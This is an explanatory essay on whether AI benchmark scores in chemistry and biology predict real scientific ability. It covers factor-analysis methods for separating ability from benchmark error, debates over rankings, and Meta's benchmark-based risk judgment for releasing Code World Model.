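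The multiple-choice format is another reason for caution. According to *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), many questions like ChemBench's can be solved by eliminating options instead of reasoning about the chemistry. GPT-4o scored 61% on ChemBench, and o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scored 64%. The benchmark has more than 2,600 questions, so the three-point gap is probably real, but it is small for models that work so differently. A test can therefore be large enough to have little sampling error and still be a poor guide to reasoning.

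An exam score is weaker evidence of practical skill for a model than for a person. A chemist who answers exam questions well has usually spent years in a laboratory and learned practical skills that the exam doesn't test. A model can learn the answers from text without acquiring those skills. Even if an exam predicted how well chemists do research, it might not predict how well models do.

Whether models match experts varies from test to test. *ChemInsight* (2026) describes models as still weaker than human experts in chemistry, but it cites work from 2025, and models have improved a lot since. The comparison is clearer in biology, where the same models took several tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model, a fairly small model for programming, with three other models that anyone can download. On the LAB-Bench tasks it used, all four scored below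 human experts, except when they had a search tool for questions about papers. On three practical biology tests from SecureBio, a biological security organisation, all four roughly matched or beat the experts.

| Test | Experts | Code World Model | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33.0% | 32.7% | 47.4% |
| Human pathogens | 31.0% | 31.2% | 48.1% |
| Virology, text questions only | 22.0% | 23.8% | 40.7% |

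Both LAB-Bench and the SecureBio tests include troubleshooting, so the difference is hard to attribute to subject matter alone. The human baselines probably explain some of it, since different people took each test under different conditions. On the molecular biology test, experts answered only questions in their own area, and a question could have several correct options, which makes full marks hard to get. "Expert level" therefore means little unless a benchmark's makers specify which experts took the test, which questions they answered and what help they had.

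### Separating ability from benchmark error

Each test may have its own quirks, so combining many tests might reveal the underlying abilities. Kearns tried this with 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The average rank correlation between sets was 0.64, much higher than most in the chemistry table. One likely reason is model size, since these models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. After Kearns adjusted for size, the average fell to 0.48.

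There were already two ways to extract abilities from such data. Factor analysis, which psychologists use, allows each test to have its own error but ignores model size. Observational scaling laws relate abilities to size, but they first summarise the scores with a technique that leaves no room for error in a single test. Kearns combines the two:

score on one set = Σ (loading × ability) + error

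ability = weight × log(parameters) + remainder

A loading measures how strongly scores on a benchmark depend on an ability. If one benchmark has many wrong reference answers, or a leak that affects only that benchmark, scores on the others don't change, so most of the effect should go into that benchmark's error term. An error that several benchmarks share is harder to remove. For example, if all the benchmarks were multiple choice, skill at eliminating options would look like an ability.

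Kearns also adjusts the scores for guessing and for flattening near the top of the scale. In the simplest factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation the sets had in common, and it followed model size. When the analysis included both the adjustments and model size, three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. This is Kearns's main evidence that a single "general ability" is mostly a stand-in for size. However, a version with the adjustments but without size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the adjustments, rather than size, seem to have split the dominant factor.

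In a direct test of prediction, the thesis by Kearns estimated models' abilities from 18 sets of puzzles, used the weaker 80% of models to relate those abilities to scores on the 19th set, and predicted how the top 20% would score on it. Repeating this for every set gave an average squared error of 1.16 for the new model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. A model's results on other tests therefore predict its score much better than its size alone does.

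The advantage over observational scaling laws is less certain. Kearns found that it was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), but used a test that did not pair the errors by set. Pairing them lowers p to about 0.18, which is still inconclusive. About 70% of the advantage comes from a single set.

The method would be hard to apply to specialised sciences at present. Kearns's main statistical model estimates 129 quantities, which is reasonable with results from thousands of language models but not feasible with the ten in SciCustom. Few expert-made science tests have results from even a hundred models, and running that many on tasks with rubrics would be expensive.

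A more practical approach is to fit a statistical model to the answers to individual questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) do this in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the report behind NIST's distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy. Their model estimates how hard each question is and how much of the variation in results comes from each source. Answers from a few language models to a few hundred questions are enough to fit it. But the estimates apply only to similar questions, so they account for sampling error but not for a benchmark's narrow coverage of the field.

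### Rankings and absolute scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends a more limited use of benchmarks. In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that their main scientific product is a ranking of models. The evidence comes from image recognition, where models' accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did not carry over to other collections, but their ranking largely did. The ranking held even on ImageNot, which researchers made as different from ImageNet as possible in everything but size.

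For ImageNot, researchers retrained every model design from scratch, so all the designs had the same preparation. But users of language models compare finished products whose developers chose different training data. Hardt accepts that this threatens rankings, because a worse model may score higher after more training on material suited to the test. The proposed remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before testing it. This would compare designs fairly, but a chemist who wants to use a model without further training needs to know how well its existing training prepared it.

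Hardt also worries about combining tasks into one ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on two tests and B beats A on a third, so A has the better average place. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tests but place between B and A on the third. A drops from second to fourth on that test, and B takes the lead overall, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of places avoids this problem, but gives tests with widely spread scores more influence on the ranking.

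Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarises Hardt's view in October 2026 that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but repairable. The chemistry results fit this view. They give no reason to assume that rankings carry over between tests, though they are too uncertain to prove that rankings no longer do so.

### From LAB-Bench scores to a decision about risk

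Developers already use such scores to make decisions. Meta wanted to release Code World Model for anyone to download and had to judge whether it might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It tested the model on parts of LAB-Bench, the SecureBio tests and several others, including private ones about work with dangerous organisms. Meta found that the model scored at or below the level of the three comparable models that were already public, and concluded that the release was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe.

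This argument requires less evidence from the tests than a claim that the model is safe would, because Meta needs to know only whether Code World Model is more capable than what people can already get, not what score would make a model dangerous. Hardt's point about rankings supports this kind of reasoning, and so does the consistency of the results. ProtocolQA, the LAB-Bench task on faulty protocols, has 82 questions and could easily miss a small lead, but a model that was really ahead would be unlikely to fall short of the best alternative on every test.

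The argument fails if the model has an advantage in an area Meta did not test. For a programming model, the obvious area to check is biology that involves writing code. Meta tested one such case, LAB-Bench's questions on DNA sequences with programming tools, and found no lead. Meta acknowledges that its tests don't cover every ability that could matter. It also did not retrain the model to be harmful, as a malicious user could, so the scores describe only the model as released.

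Low scores are stronger evidence about other work in the field than high scores would have been, because a model that can find the error in a protocol may still fail at the rest of the work. This holds only if the testers gave the model a fair chance to do well.

### Results in real laboratories

To test prediction directly, researchers could have laboratories use models with known benchmark scores on real projects, then compare the models' ranking on the benchmark with their ranking on the projects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6, they would need about 19 models, each used on enough projects to give a stable result. With fewer models, they could still find out whether a large difference in scores goes with a noticeable difference in laboratory results.

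The closest evidence suggests that absolute scores are poor predictors of performance on other work in the field. In AI Scientists' Last Exam, the project with automated laboratories, GPT-5.5 scored far lower on real equipment than in simulation. Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on NIST's draft guidance, mention a growing number of field reports of AI agents that do worse in use than on benchmarks. Such reports may over-represent failures, since people have more reason to write about an agent that disappointed them.

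The Princeton researchers also tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and argue that accuracy is not enough without reliability. Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in reliability. If an agent attempts 70 tasks three times each and succeeds 30% of the time, it could have solved the same 21 tasks every time or 63 tasks once each. The first agent is useful to a laboratory that knows which tasks it can handle, but someone would need to check every result from the second because nobody could tell in advance which attempt would work.

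A laboratory can get more relevant evidence by testing two candidate models on 20 of its own past problems whose causes it has since discovered but never published. A test this small will reveal only large differences. If one model solves six problems that the other fails, and the other solves none that the first fails, the chance of a result this one-sided between equally good models is about 3%. With three such problems the chance is 25%, and the laboratory might as well choose the cheaper model.
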